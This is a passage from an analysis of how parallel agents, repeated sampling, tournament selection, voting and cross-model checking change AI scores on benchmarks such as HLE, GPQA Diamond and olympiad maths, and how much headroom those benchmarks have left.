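xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy as several independent agents that work in parallel and then "cross-evaluate" each other's outputs. The leaderboard that lists Gemini 3.1 Pro has Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4% on HLE, in a result from July 2025. Google's comparison put the ordinary Grok 4 at 25.4% without tools. It would be a mistake to credit the 19-point difference to the parallel agents, because the leaderboard doesn't state whether Heavy had tools. If it did, tools alone could explain 8 to 13 of those points, judging by the other companies' models.

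Grok 4 Heavy had no API at the time of Epoch AI's review, so outsiders couldn't test it systematically. xAI suggested sampling the ordinary Grok 4 several times and looking at the best answer. MathArena, a group that runs independent maths tests, did something similar on the 2025 IMO. Grok 4 wrote 32 solutions to each problem and then judged them in a knockout tournament. The selected solutions earned 12% of the marks, or 21% with a prompt that made Grok write fuller proofs, and none earned more than 3 of the 7 marks for a problem. In MathArena's earlier work, the same selection method had almost doubled reasoning models' scores on proofs. The most likely reason for the difference is coverage, since a tournament can't select a complete proof if none of the 32 solutions contains one.

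Coverage can also depend on how the model is prompted. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported that the public Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% on the same olympiad using only prompts and a program around the model. Epoch AI hadn't verified this in depth but found it plausible. If the result is correct, it matches the score of Google DeepMind's (2025) advanced version of Deep Think, which solved five of the six problems. That would be strong evidence that outside methods can still add a great deal to a reasoning model, at least on proofs.

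OpenAI's Pro models are harder to assess. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra Pro to subscribers on its more expensive plans but doesn't explain how Pro differs from the ordinary version or include Pro in the tables of results. The ordinary version scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 57.2% on HLE with tools.

According to McFadyen and colleagues' list, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used eight independent attempts per question when it tested its Kimi K2 Thinking model on HLE. It's unclear from the number alone whether the company averaged the eight scores or merged the eight answers into one. Averaging gives a more precise estimate of one attempt's accuracy, while merging is mixture-of-agents and can raise the score.

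Newer launches give even less to compare. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has a chart of five benchmarks that doesn't include GPQA or HLE. Google has also moved towards teams of agents. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* that Google previewed a "swarm" feature in Antigravity, its coding tool.

### Using more than one company's models

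Models from different companies could in principle correct each other on HLE. In *Trust but Verify*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted GPT-5.5's answers by confidence. Sorting doesn't raise the score, because the system still always returns GPT-5.5's answer. It mainly helps decide which answers an expert should check.

To raise the score, the system would have to replace some answers. If it used Gemini's own answers for the low-confidence 48% of questions, the score would rise only if Gemini got more than 31% of them right, which was GPT-5.5's score on them. If Gemini got 40% right, the total would rise by about 4 points. Gemini might well fall short of that, because another strong model found these questions difficult, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even across companies.

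A model from a third company could break ties. But a fair test compares any such system with its strongest member using the same total number of tokens, because several attempts by that model may gain as much as one attempt by each of the three.

### How much room is left?

The methods help very little on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%, which leaves eight of the 198 questions, and some of those may have wrong answer keys. The six models in OpenAI's table score from 92.6% to 96.0%, a difference of seven questions, and each score is already that model's highest at any effort setting.

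With so few questions, a method would need a nearly perfect score to show a clear gain. To reach the 5% level in a paired test, it would have to correct at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eight errors without changing any of its 190 right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Deep Think's gain of 1.9 points is about four questions, too few to reach that level even if Deep Think missed none that the baseline got right.

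HLE leaves more room for improvement, since the best model in OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 65.0% with tools. Part of the remaining gap comes from wrong answer keys, which is one reason to prefer HLE-Diamond, the corrected subset. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original HLE as legacy exams and includes HLE-Diamond in its main index.

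Newer models have improved both by solving new questions and by solving old ones more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. From the oldest of the six models to the newest, the share of HLE questions within reach rose by about 19 points, and the success rate on questions already within reach rose by about 22 points. The number of tokens needed to solve a question already within reach didn't fall measurably.

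This distinction matters because the four methods are better at making a model succeed consistently on tasks it can already do than at enabling it to do new ones. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. The gains are similar in points, but the three extra attempts recovered 93% of Astra's failures and only 29% of Sol's. Nearly all of Astra's failures were on tasks it could solve some of the time, while most of Sol's were on tasks it couldn't solve in four attempts. A good selector could therefore recover a much larger share of Astra's failures, even though Astra has fewer in total.

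Consistency is also a problem on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to succeed on every try and every variant, they averaged 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%; *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. The exam somewhat exaggerates everyday unreliability because it uses only starting prompts that at least one of five models got wrong.

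Voting should help with failures of this kind. If a model answers a simple question correctly three times out of four, a vote over five samples is right at least about 90% of the time, and over nine at least 95%. But across the 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than on text. If a model misjudges the picture in most of its samples, a vote will return the same wrong count.
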